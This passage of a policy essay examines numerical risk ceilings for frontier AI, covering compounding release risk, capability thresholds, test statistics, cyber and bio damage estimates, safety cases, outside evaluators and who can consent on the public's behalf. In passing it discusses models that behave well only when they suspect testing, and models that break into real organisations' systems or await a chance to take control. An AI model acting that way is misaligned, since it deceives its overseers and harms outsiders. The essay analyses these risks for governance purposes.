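| NASA's crew requirement | 1 in 270 per mission | 30 million |
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in a million for the bomb tests | 24,000 |
| FAA's individual limit | 1 in a million per launch | 8,000 |
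| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year | 80 to 8 |
| FAA's collective limit | 1 in 80 trillion per launch | 0.0001 |
| Kent, without future generations | 1 in a million billion per year | 0.000008 |

Some people in the industry believe the actual risk is above every figure in the table. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who shares that view can conclude that development is too dangerous without choosing between the ceilings. The choice matters most to people who think the risk is small but are unsure how small.

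Even small differences in risk matter a great deal when so many lives are at stake. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is unsure how worried to be, but he points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million expected lives.

### How a small risk adds up

Häggström objects to a 2% ceiling mainly because companies would apply it repeatedly. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude and Gemini.

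Suppose that each release has a probability p of causing a catastrophe. The world gets through one release safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent releases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere along the way is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 2% per release, 35 releases give

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.507,

so a catastrophe is more likely than not. At 1 in 270 it takes 187 releases to pass one half. At one in a million, 35 releases add up to only about 35 in a million, because for very small risks the formula is almost the same as multiplying p by n.

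The group of collider physicists with the bound of 1 in 50 million wrongly inferred that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years each. By this formula, if the risk per run were as high as the bound allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

Real AI releases are not independent, which can lower the total risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the usual way of training models always produces one that attacks people, and otherwise no danger at all. If the first release were safe, the rest would be too, so 35 releases would carry a total risk of 2%, not 51%. But if later models are more capable, each could also be more dangerous, which would raise the total. A regulator that wanted to keep the total at 2% over 35 independent releases would have to limit the risk of each one to about 1 in 1,700.

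### Per model, per developer or per year

The total risk a ceiling allows depends on what the regulator applies it to. Suppose that five companies each release four models a year, and that the ceiling is one in a million. If it applies to each model, the world's total risk can reach 20 in a million a year, or 160,000 expected deaths. If it applies to each developer's activities over a year, the total can reach 5 in a million, or 40,000 expected deaths. If it applies to the whole world, the total stays at one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths.

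A ceiling per model is the simplest to apply, since one company makes one decision. But companies update their models constantly, and a company that split a large upgrade into ten small ones would get ten allowances. The ceiling would also have to cover training and use by staff, because the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

A yearly ceiling for each developer closes these gaps, but the total risk allowed would still grow with every new company. Only a yearly ceiling for the whole world limits the total risk to the public.

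Ziosi and colleagues mention another kind of limit, used by European transport regulators, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the best existing ones. This works well when a new train replaces an old one. But a new AI model usually joins the others already in use, so total risk can rise even if each model is as safe as the last.

A worldwide ceiling would have to be divided among developers, and every obvious method has a drawback. Equal shares would shrink whenever a company entered the market, and would allow a careless developer as much risk as a careful one. Allocating shares first come, first served would encourage companies to rush. If a regulator sold shares, a developer with good safeguards could do more useful work with each one, but so could a developer that understated its risk. The FAA's advisory committee could not agree on a yearly risk budget for rockets,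 even though the ways rockets can kill people are much better understood than the ways AI could.

In the worst case, one company ignores the ceiling and uses up the whole allowance. The others must then either stop, which leaves only the least responsible company continuing, or keep their shares, which takes the world over its ceiling. According to Fortune (2026), Russell thinks the heads of the main AI companies would each like to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. A shared ceiling would help only if someone could enforce it against all of them. NDTV reports that Russell has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

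### Using a ceiling to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues (2024) recommend that companies define risk ceilings, which they call risk thresholds, but not yet rely on them to decide whether to release a model, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. Companies should instead use the ceilings to set their capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly by testing capabilities.

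The first step is to choose a risk ceiling for a stated harm. The second is to map the ways a model could lead to that harm. The third is to find the capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the ceiling without further safeguards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ceiling for a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people is an added risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and that ten groups of novices would attempt one with a model's help. Without safeguards, the model reaches the ceiling when it gives each group a one-in-a-million chance of success:

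10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001.

The developer would set its capability threshold there. If a later model raised each group's chance to 1 in 1,000, bringing the risk back to the ceiling would require safeguards that stopped 99.9% of attempts. A filter that stopped 99% would leave the risk at ten times the ceiling, though someone who had only a capability threshold might think it adequate.

This approach lets a company treat different dangers consistently. It can compare thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons by the deaths each would allow, whereas nobody can say directly whether skill at hacking is more dangerous than skill at biology. The company also sets the acceptable risk before it knows what its new model can do, when it has less reason to rationalize a convenient answer. And it can choose whichever safeguards work best.

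The scope of each ceiling matters as much as the number. A company with separate ceilings for five kinds of attack could allow five times as much risk as one with a single ceiling at the same level. A limit on harm within 12 months might miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk a model adds, which depends on the baseline chosen.

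Koessler and colleagues' proposal is weaker than the FAA's limits, because a company whose estimated risk was above the ceiling could still go ahead if it distrusted the estimate or thought the benefits were large enough. They suggest that a company exceeding the ceiling could at least be required to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, has developed a similar method. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* proposes that a developer turn its ceiling into pairs of capability thresholds and the safeguards needed at each. The post argues that companies already choose an acceptable risk whenever they set a capability threshold, even if they don't notice. It describes a typical argument in which two people seem to disagree about a model's abilities. One fears that the model could cause more than a million deaths.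 When somebody asks how likely that is, the other puts the chance at 5% and turns out to find that acceptable.

SaferAI began testing its approach on cyberattacks, and Ziosi and colleagues list several later projects that tie capability thresholds to detailed scenarios and tiers of risk. Researchers have made more progress on the method than companies have on choosing a numerical ceiling.

### Whether nuclear power and aviation are good models

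At the 2025 AI Action Summit, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UK's AI Security Institute brought together AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the discussion under the warning "Beware the analogy". US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Participants doubted that anyone could set comparable limits for frontier AI, which is new, keeps changing and has caused few incidents to learn from. It also has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it might do harm.

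Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators first discussed such limits. SaferAI's post adds that early estimates of nuclear risk were poor, but that producing them forced experts to publish their methods and open those methods to criticism. Both the estimates and the reactors later improved.

This is a good reason to start estimating, but there may be less time to improve the estimates for AI than there was for reactors. A reactor can run for decades with much the same design, while a leading AI model may have a successor within months. Engineers could also learn from reactor accidents that fell far short of the worst case. Near misses with AI could similarly help in estimating the risk of cyberattacks, but they would be a less reliable guide to the risk from a model that behaved well until it could take control.

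The breadth of AI's uses is easier to deal with. Koessler and colleagues point out that a regulator can decide which harms a developer must count, for instance including an epidemic that a model helped someone to start but leaving out the effects of unemployment. Participants at the summit also warned against applying one standard to every danger when the evidence differs so much. That suggests starting with harms such as cybercrime, for which there are records, and treating any figure for extinction as much more tentative.

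### Benefits and the cost of delay

A ceiling on risk applies regardless of the benefits. Russell's ceiling would forbid the medical research model imagined earlier, which was expected to save far more people than it killed, but would allow a useless chatbot with a risk of 1 in 10 billion.

Aaronson blames this kind of caution for part of climate change. In his account, activists in the 1970s and 1980s helped make nuclear power so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more fossil fuel instead. Regulation was only one of the things that held nuclear power back, but the example shows how a strict limit on one danger can increase another. If AI could prevent pandemics or wars, a limit based only on the deaths AI might cause could have the same effect.

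One answer is to set two limits, as in the British nuclear industry. There, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. Critics say this phrase is vague and discourages innovation, but it leaves room for judgement.

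Suppose an AI regulator adopted Russell's looser figure, 1 in 100 million a year, as the upper limit and 1 in 10 billion as the lower limit. A developer with a promising medical model and a risk of 1 in a billion could argue that too many patients would die if it spent another year on precautions. A developer whose model was only slightly better at writing advertisements could not make that argument and would have to take the extra precautions. Neither developer could exceed the upper limit, whatever the benefits.

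A fixed limit on risk would sometimes block a release that would have done more good than harm. It is still useful because the people who want the release usually estimate both its benefits and its risk, and they may be wrong about either.

Benefits can also influence where the upper limit is set. Koessler and colleagues read the usual rule, that no benefit can justify a risk above the limit, as applying once the limit is in force. They think that whoever sets it should always consider the benefits. AI's benefits are difficult to estimate. International shipping regulators have estimated an industry's benefits from its revenue, but a scientific discovery that anyone can use may earn its developer almost nothing. Still, a society that expected AI to save 100,000 lives a year could reasonably choose a much looser upper limit than Russell's, provided it did so before a particular company needed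 the looser limit.

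## Whether anyone could show that an AI system is under a ceiling

A ceiling protects people only if someone can tell whether a system is under it. NASA badly misjudged the shuttle's risk, but its engineers at least know what to measure on a capsule. AI developers know less about what to measure on their systems.

### What a risk assessment needs

A probabilistic risk assessment needs a list of the ways a system can fail and a rate for each failure. The rates have to be measured in conditions that resemble real use, over enough independent trials that chance has little effect on them.

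The first difficulty is listing the ways a system could fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of assessment to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors. The method works if engineers can specify in advance how the machine might fail. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose model, because people keep finding new uses for it. But part of the gap is due to neglect, since Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

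Failure rates are also hard to measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test in which a model tries to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. No model managed it before 2026. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Models also get further when they have more computing power, with no sign yet of levelling off. A model that always fails with little computing power may succeed for an attacker who has more, so it has no single success rate.

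### Three million trials

Suppose a regulator requires a failure rate below one in a million per use. If the rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure would be (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999999) ≈ 3,000,000.

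If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total. If the developer changes the model, the old trials may no longer count.

A popular chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day reaches three million in about 43 minutes. A regulator could therefore enforce such a limit on a failure that is easy to recognise, such as showing one customer another customer's address. But the calculation assumes that failures occur at random. An attacker can search for the one request in a million that gets past a filter, then reuse it and share it with others.

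This method does not work for a global catastrophe. If each AI release counts as one trial and 100 releases have passed without a catastrophe, the same formula shows only that the risk per release is probably below about 3%, which does not meet even Aaronson's ceiling of 2%. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take three million releases without a catastrophe. Those releases would also have to be as dangerous as the next model, but later models will be more capable than earlier ones. If the catastrophe is extinction, the record is also biased, because people can count the releases only if none has killed everyone.

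### A certificate for a stated failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems in two stages. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions the certificate covers. Testers then estimate the system's failure rate under those conditions, and the system passes only if the upper bound of their estimate is within the limit.

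Their example is a car's emergency brake, which has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. Checking directly, with 95% confidence, that the brake meets this limit would take three billion hours of driving without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Levy and Perl avoid this by estimating the failure rate without waiting for failures. Their software makes many slightly altered copies of each test image and records how confident the network is in its highest-scoring wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to those scores and uses the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. This is much faster, but it relies on the curve staying accurate far beyond the data. In one check, on text with simulated typing errors, the method gave a robustness score of 94.44% when the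 exact score was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters there, but it is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion. Under the formula that Levy and Perl use, reducing the margin of error to one in a billion, with 99% confidence, would also take more than two billion billion images. The method looks more promising for looser limits.

The public still has to make the hardest choice, which is where to set the limit. Levy and Perl want the limit to come from a process that the people affected could accept as legitimate, but they do not specify how to run one. The authority also has to choose which conditions the certificate covers, and this can matter as much as the limit. For example, a certificate that covers glare and scratches gives no evidence about how the system performs in snow.

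The method does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the certified range. These exclusions are reasonable for a brake, but for a frontier model they leave out most of what people fear, because a terrorist would misuse a model deliberately and a model's attempt to take control would be unlike anything in the tests.

### From a ransomware gang to a dollar figure

For misuse, researchers have to estimate what attackers will do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

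The researchers first estimated the yearly damage without AI. They assumed 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. To succeed, a gang has to get into the network, gain an administrator's powers, spread to other machines and complete several further steps. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The total is

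10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Every input depends on several smaller judgements. To get 10 gangs, the researchers began with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who use other people's ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs attack smaller companies, that 40% of that group both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs that do both get in through a software flaw. The 40% for stealing and encrypting data was the most directly usable figure they could find, but several other sources reported data theft in more than 80% of ransomware cases. Using 90% instead would give about 21 gangs and double the estimated damage.

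Next, they estimated how much AI would help. Nine cybersecurity experts considered how each input would change if the gangs had a model that could solve particular test problems. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers, then estimated again. Because this process is slow, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

Based on the simulated experts' answers, the estimated yearly damage with the best AI of late 2025 ranges from $8.8 million (5th percentile) to $1.75 billion (95th percentile), about 200 times as much. The human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. Not all of the human experts' answers were careful. For one input, an expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked the latter.

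The model also assumes that the gangs can get around any safeguards on the AI, and it leaves out improvements in their victims' defences. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The exercise is still useful for showing where experts disagree. Their estimates varied far more for the number of gangs and the damage per attack than for the chances of success at each step. Better crime statistics might therefore narrow the range more than another test of AI models would.

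### Estimates for biological attacks

There is much less data on biological attacks. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by 0.0085), so the result depends heavily on how far the disease would spread as well as on what AI can do.

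A survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, produced similar figures. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The experts did not expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but later tests found that it already had, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Their estimates of epidemic risk are harder to test than their forecasts of AI abilities, so they deserve at least as much caution.

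Experiments can improve such estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial that tested whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, did better than the biosecurity and virology experts. After the participants saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak covered a much narrower range, and most were slightly lower. The participants were at least responding to evidence, though their agreement doesn't prove that they were right.

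A poor experiment can give false comfort. The developer of a model called Beam gave novices five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or a rival model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that because the sample was small and one result was far from the rest, the developer could "only conclude" that neither model gave novices material help. But the small sample was a reason to leave open whether the models helped.

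Even a good trial of attack planning tests only part of what an attack requires. Hands-on laboratory skill is hard to measure, as experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026), and existing tests mostly cover the knowledge an attacker would need. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common limit for biological risk but concluded the evidence was too limited to support a number.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

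The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates of extinction risk should not guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by deriving it from a well-tested theory. Forecasters can do neither for extinction from AI, so they have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check how accurate that judgement is for events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would make sense across a wide range of estimates.

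This objection is strong against any single estimate of extinction risk, including a low one. It is weaker against estimates of cybercrime, whose victims can be counted. Insurers can model losses that occur at some average rate and vary in size. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a model of this kind for frontier AI, but acknowledges that it is difficult to anticipate all the plausible paths to extreme harm.

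One reply is that decisions already depend on such probabilities. An executive who approves the imaginary medical model because it should save more lives than it takes is assuming that its chance of killing everyone is below 1 in 80,000, even if nobody has written that down. Writing the assumption down lets other people challenge it, but doesn't make it true.

Even a wide range of estimates can rule out some options. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure taken from California's AI law. Their estimate depends on the total damage without AI, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. At the bottom of that range, the added damage is about $14 billion. If better defences also cancelled out all the added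 damage from simple attacks such as phishing, about $3.7 billion would be left. All three estimates are above $1 billion, so a regulator would not need to know which was right to rule out public access.

The conclusion is only as reliable as its inputs, many of which are the researchers' own guesses. The comparison with $1 billion is also loose, because the law's figure applies to a single incident, whereas most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes. The conclusion would be a poor basis for banning a model now, but critics can challenge particular inputs, and victim surveys could eventually show whether crime rose as predicted.

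The same reasoning is weaker for extinction. Suppose the risk from a year of AI development is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10. That whole range is above Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million, so a regulator could reject the year's plans without settling on a figure. But someone who believes the true risk is practically zero will not accept the lower end, and no data can force them to. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to the ends of a range as much as to its middle.

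### What tests miss

Three million clean trials are evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may be able to recognise that it is being tested. If it behaved well only when it suspected a test, more tests of the same kind would increase its developer's confidence without reducing the risk.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes almost the reverse problem. In four incidents, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models gave too little weight to signs that the targets were real, and carried on.

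The test setup failed first, exposing outsiders to a danger it was supposed to measure safely. Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour reckless, which was a separate problem. It found no attempt at concealment, which is some reassurance that the models were not deliberately deceiving their testers. But a model may wrongly believe it is in a simulation and do things it would otherwise avoid.

The model's score might not reveal either problem. If a test awards points for breaking into a target, a model that breaks into the wrong computer may only look capable. The incidents also weaken the assumption that trials are independent. One configuration error can affect every trial that uses the same setup, so a thousand trials may provide little more evidence about containment than one.

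Developers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by making it more realistic, for example by having the model repeat tasks that real users have given it. But the most realistic test of a hacking model would use real tools on a real network, where a mistake by the testers would do the most damage.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, for example that a model cannot attack outside computers during training. The developer breaks this into smaller claims: the model has no route to the internet, monitors would notice an attempt to create one, and staff could stop the model in time. Each needs evidence, such as a network inspection or a drill in which staff have to shut the model down.

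This gives reviewers more to examine than a test score. Someone who had to defend the claim that a model had no route to the internet might have found the configuration error in Anthropic's tests. Reviewers can also consider dangers that nobody can safely test. OpenAI's procedure, in which a second staff member writes a dissent, should make weak claims harder to overlook.

A safety case does not automatically produce a probability, and multiplying its parts can mislead. Suppose that each of the three protections fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

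0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or exactly one in a million. But suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that disables all three, such as giving the model an administrator's password. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher. Adding a fourth protection that the same password could switch off would hardly help. Using a safety case to support a ceiling of one in a million therefore requires extraordinary confidence that the argument has not missed a common cause.

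### What outside evaluators can see, publish and block

Someone other than the developer should check these arguments. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
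|---|---|---|
| See | Much of what employees can see | What falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| Publish | Reports that Anthropic can narrowly redact but not veto | Their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Block | No announced power to stop a release | No announced power to stop a release |

This is better than reading a company's report after a release, because people inside the company can compare its account with its records and ask about tests the report left out. They could also replace some of the guesses in the quantitative models. For example, Anterola and colleagues had to guess how much checking customers' identities and monitoring their activity would reduce harm. An evaluator with access to the company's records could measure how often banned customers get back in or attacks go unnoticed.

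Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that access still varies between developers, that companies often choose what outsiders may test, and that nothing ensures the companies act on the findings. Unlike NASA's technical authorities, an evaluator who finds a serious danger has to rely on warning the company and perhaps the public, which may embarrass the company into stopping.

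### Who should have to prove what

Regulators could set numerical limits now for failures that happen often enough to measure. They could limit how often a model leaks private data, or how often a filter lets through a fixed set of dangerous requests when testers keep rewording them. These limits would be useful, but meeting them would not show that the risk of a catastrophe was low.

A regulator could set a provisional ceiling for ordinary cybercrime in dollars a year. Because the estimates are so uncertain, a cautious regulator would compare the upper end of the range with the ceiling, which would reward developers for collecting better data. Estimates for biological attacks are good enough to help decide on precautions, such as which requests to block first, but not to certify that a model is under a ceiling. Nobody could currently show that a model meets Russell's ceiling for loss of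 control, or even one a thousand times looser.

When the evidence is this weak, the outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Nearly every release will pass if critics must show that a model is above the ceiling, but a strict ceiling on extinction risk becomes a ban on releases if developers must show that their models are below it.

The burden of proof should fall mainly on the developer, which creates the danger, profits from the model and holds most of the evidence. US law already puts that burden on rocket companies, which must satisfy the FAA before they launch. The best objection is that nobody could prove that the chance of extinction is as low as one in 100 million, so demanding that proof could keep a useful model from saving lives. A developer can show that its containment withstands determined attempts to break it, that no single mistake can disable every safeguard,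 and that it reports its near misses, so a regulator could require proof of those things instead. Some risk that nobody can measure would remain, and the company that wants to release the model should not be the one to decide whether to accept it.

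## How consent could be given for a whole population

If the company that wants to release a model should not decide whether to accept the remaining risk, someone else has to. If each of the world's eight billion people had a veto, any one of them could stop the release, so any workable procedure has to let some people decide on behalf of others.

| Procedure | Who agrees | What they know | Can they refuse? | Who has no say |
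|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official decides | One appointed person | The full technical case, including secrets | Yes | People to whom the official does not answer |
| A legislature sets a limit and a regulator applies it | Elected members, then specialist staff | Members know the general danger, and staff know each model | Yes, if the law lets the regulator block a release | Foreigners, children, future generations |
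| A citizens' assembly | Perhaps 100 people chosen by lot | Evidence from opposing experts over several weekends | Only if the government has promised to follow their advice | Everyone else |
| A referendum | A majority of voters | Whatever they learn from the campaign | Yes | Foreigners, children, future generations |
| A lawsuit | Nobody, though a judge may order a halt | Evidence the companies have to disclose | Only if the companies broke a law | People who cannot bring a case |

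### Standing to consent for someone else

The right to consent for another person comes from a relationship with that person, and expertise does not replace it. For example, a parent can consent to a child's operation, but a surgeon who is a stranger to the child cannot.

To have standing to consent for citizens, a public official must be appointed under rules made by the citizens' representatives, answer to those representatives, and be removable by someone acting for the citizens. NASA's Administrator, who consents to some risks on the public's behalf, roughly meets these conditions. Congress can demand explanations, and the President can dismiss the Administrator.

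The head of an AI company has no such relationship with the public. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, and shareholders elect most boards. Anthropic went public in November 2026, less than two weeks before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published new proposals for regulation (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Members of the public can now buy its shares, but their influence generally depends on how many they own. A farmer with no savings bears the same risk from a model as a pension fund manager, but has no vote and cannot choose the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

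Chief executives also profit from the decision. A guardian who stood to gain from a child's operation would normally have to let someone else decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere about the dangers but observes that he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf is right that sincerity does not remove a conflict of interest, although delaying the share sale would not in itself have made any model safer.

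A defender of the companies could reply that an elected government has already left the decision to them, and that Americans who dislike this can elect someone else. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has said that it is up to developers to make their technology safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the main companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, to police themselves.

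This is the best case for the companies' standing, but it is weak. A government that lets people do something dangerous has not agreed to the danger on everyone's behalf. NASA's Administrator consents to a particular launch, with a description of its risk. No comparable official has examined a frontier model and found its risk to the public acceptable. OpenAI does not claim a public mandate. Writing on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asks for "democratically accountable standards" to replace them.

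### Licences

Government agencies already settle this for nuclear power, aviation and medicines. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the agencies generally define how much risk is acceptable, taking the benefits into account, and that companies then have to show that their products are safe enough.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a reactor's operator to show that the yearly chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 and that the yearly chance of a large release of radioactivity is below 1 in a million. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter. In both countries, a company needs separate licences to build, run and dismantle a reactor, and the regulator can withdraw a licence after an inspection.

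Under this system, citizens elect a legislature, which creates the regulator and can change its instructions. They do not consent to each reactor. This is a weak form of consent, but France and the United States have different limits, which at least suggests that the public's representatives had a real choice.

The system also separates a question of values from a question of fact. Engineers are better than voters at estimating the chance of a meltdown, but they have no special authority to decide how large a chance their neighbours should tolerate. Levy and Perl point out that a publicly stated limit also makes it possible to refute a certificate. Anyone with access can retest the certified system, and if it exceeds the limit, the certificate fails.

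Such rules have often come late. Behrens and Özcan give the example of federally owned dams in the United States, which had no general safety law until 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed. Countries cannot rely on learning from failures in this way when a failure could kill everyone.

### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that careful developers and governments can make the risk of disaster from AI very small, though not zero. He rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If care can reduce the risk, that is a good reason to regulate how companies build AI, but it leaves open who decides whether the risk is small enough.

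His outline for a law would give the government part of that decision. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a company would assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or gave one to its staff. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test the model for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. Evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. The law would also impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successor, and limit how fast the whole industry advanced.

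The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Officials would have to follow a defined process, so that they could not act arbitrarily or in secret. The Hugging Face break-in showed why it is important to include training. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for a government power to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models.

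How effective this power was would depend partly on the meaning of "unacceptable", for which the principles Stanton lists include no figure. Unless Congress supplied one, an official would have to decide case by case, probably under heavy pressure from a company that had already spent billions of dollars on the model.

The other choice is whether a company may proceed if the government does nothing. A licensing system requires the company to wait for permission, while a power to block lets it go ahead unless somebody stops it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this weakness in OpenAI's proposed federal framework. CAISI, a US government centre, would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

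Suppose five companies each release four models a year, an evaluation takes six weeks, and CAISI has one team that can do it. The team can finish eight evaluations a year, so 12 of the 20 models would be released without one. Three teams could evaluate all 20. The companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a larger CAISI if releases had to wait for the evaluation, but a reason to keep it small if they could release a model once the deadline passed, whether or not the evaluation was finished.

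None of this is certain to become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate Democrats say that AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

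### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks made this charge against Amodei's plan, because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small companies cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and 40% of the revenue of one earning $50 million.

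Lehane wants the rules to cover only the few well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems, which would exempt small companies. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. An exemption based on what a model can do would address both concerns better than one based on the size of the company. A small firm would then bear the expense of complying only if its model were dangerous.

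People who favour regulation make a different version of the charge. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to require the kinds of tests Anthropic already does, which would give the company an advantage. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is wrong to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karpf, writing in September, is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside the companies. Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there eventually if they earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, and thinks they are no longer independent if the companies' own funders pay them well. Karpf adds that, unlike bank examiners, they would have no law behind them. In November, Amodei proposed making evaluators compulsory and said that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. That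 answers part of Karpf's objection, but it would still matter who paid the evaluators.

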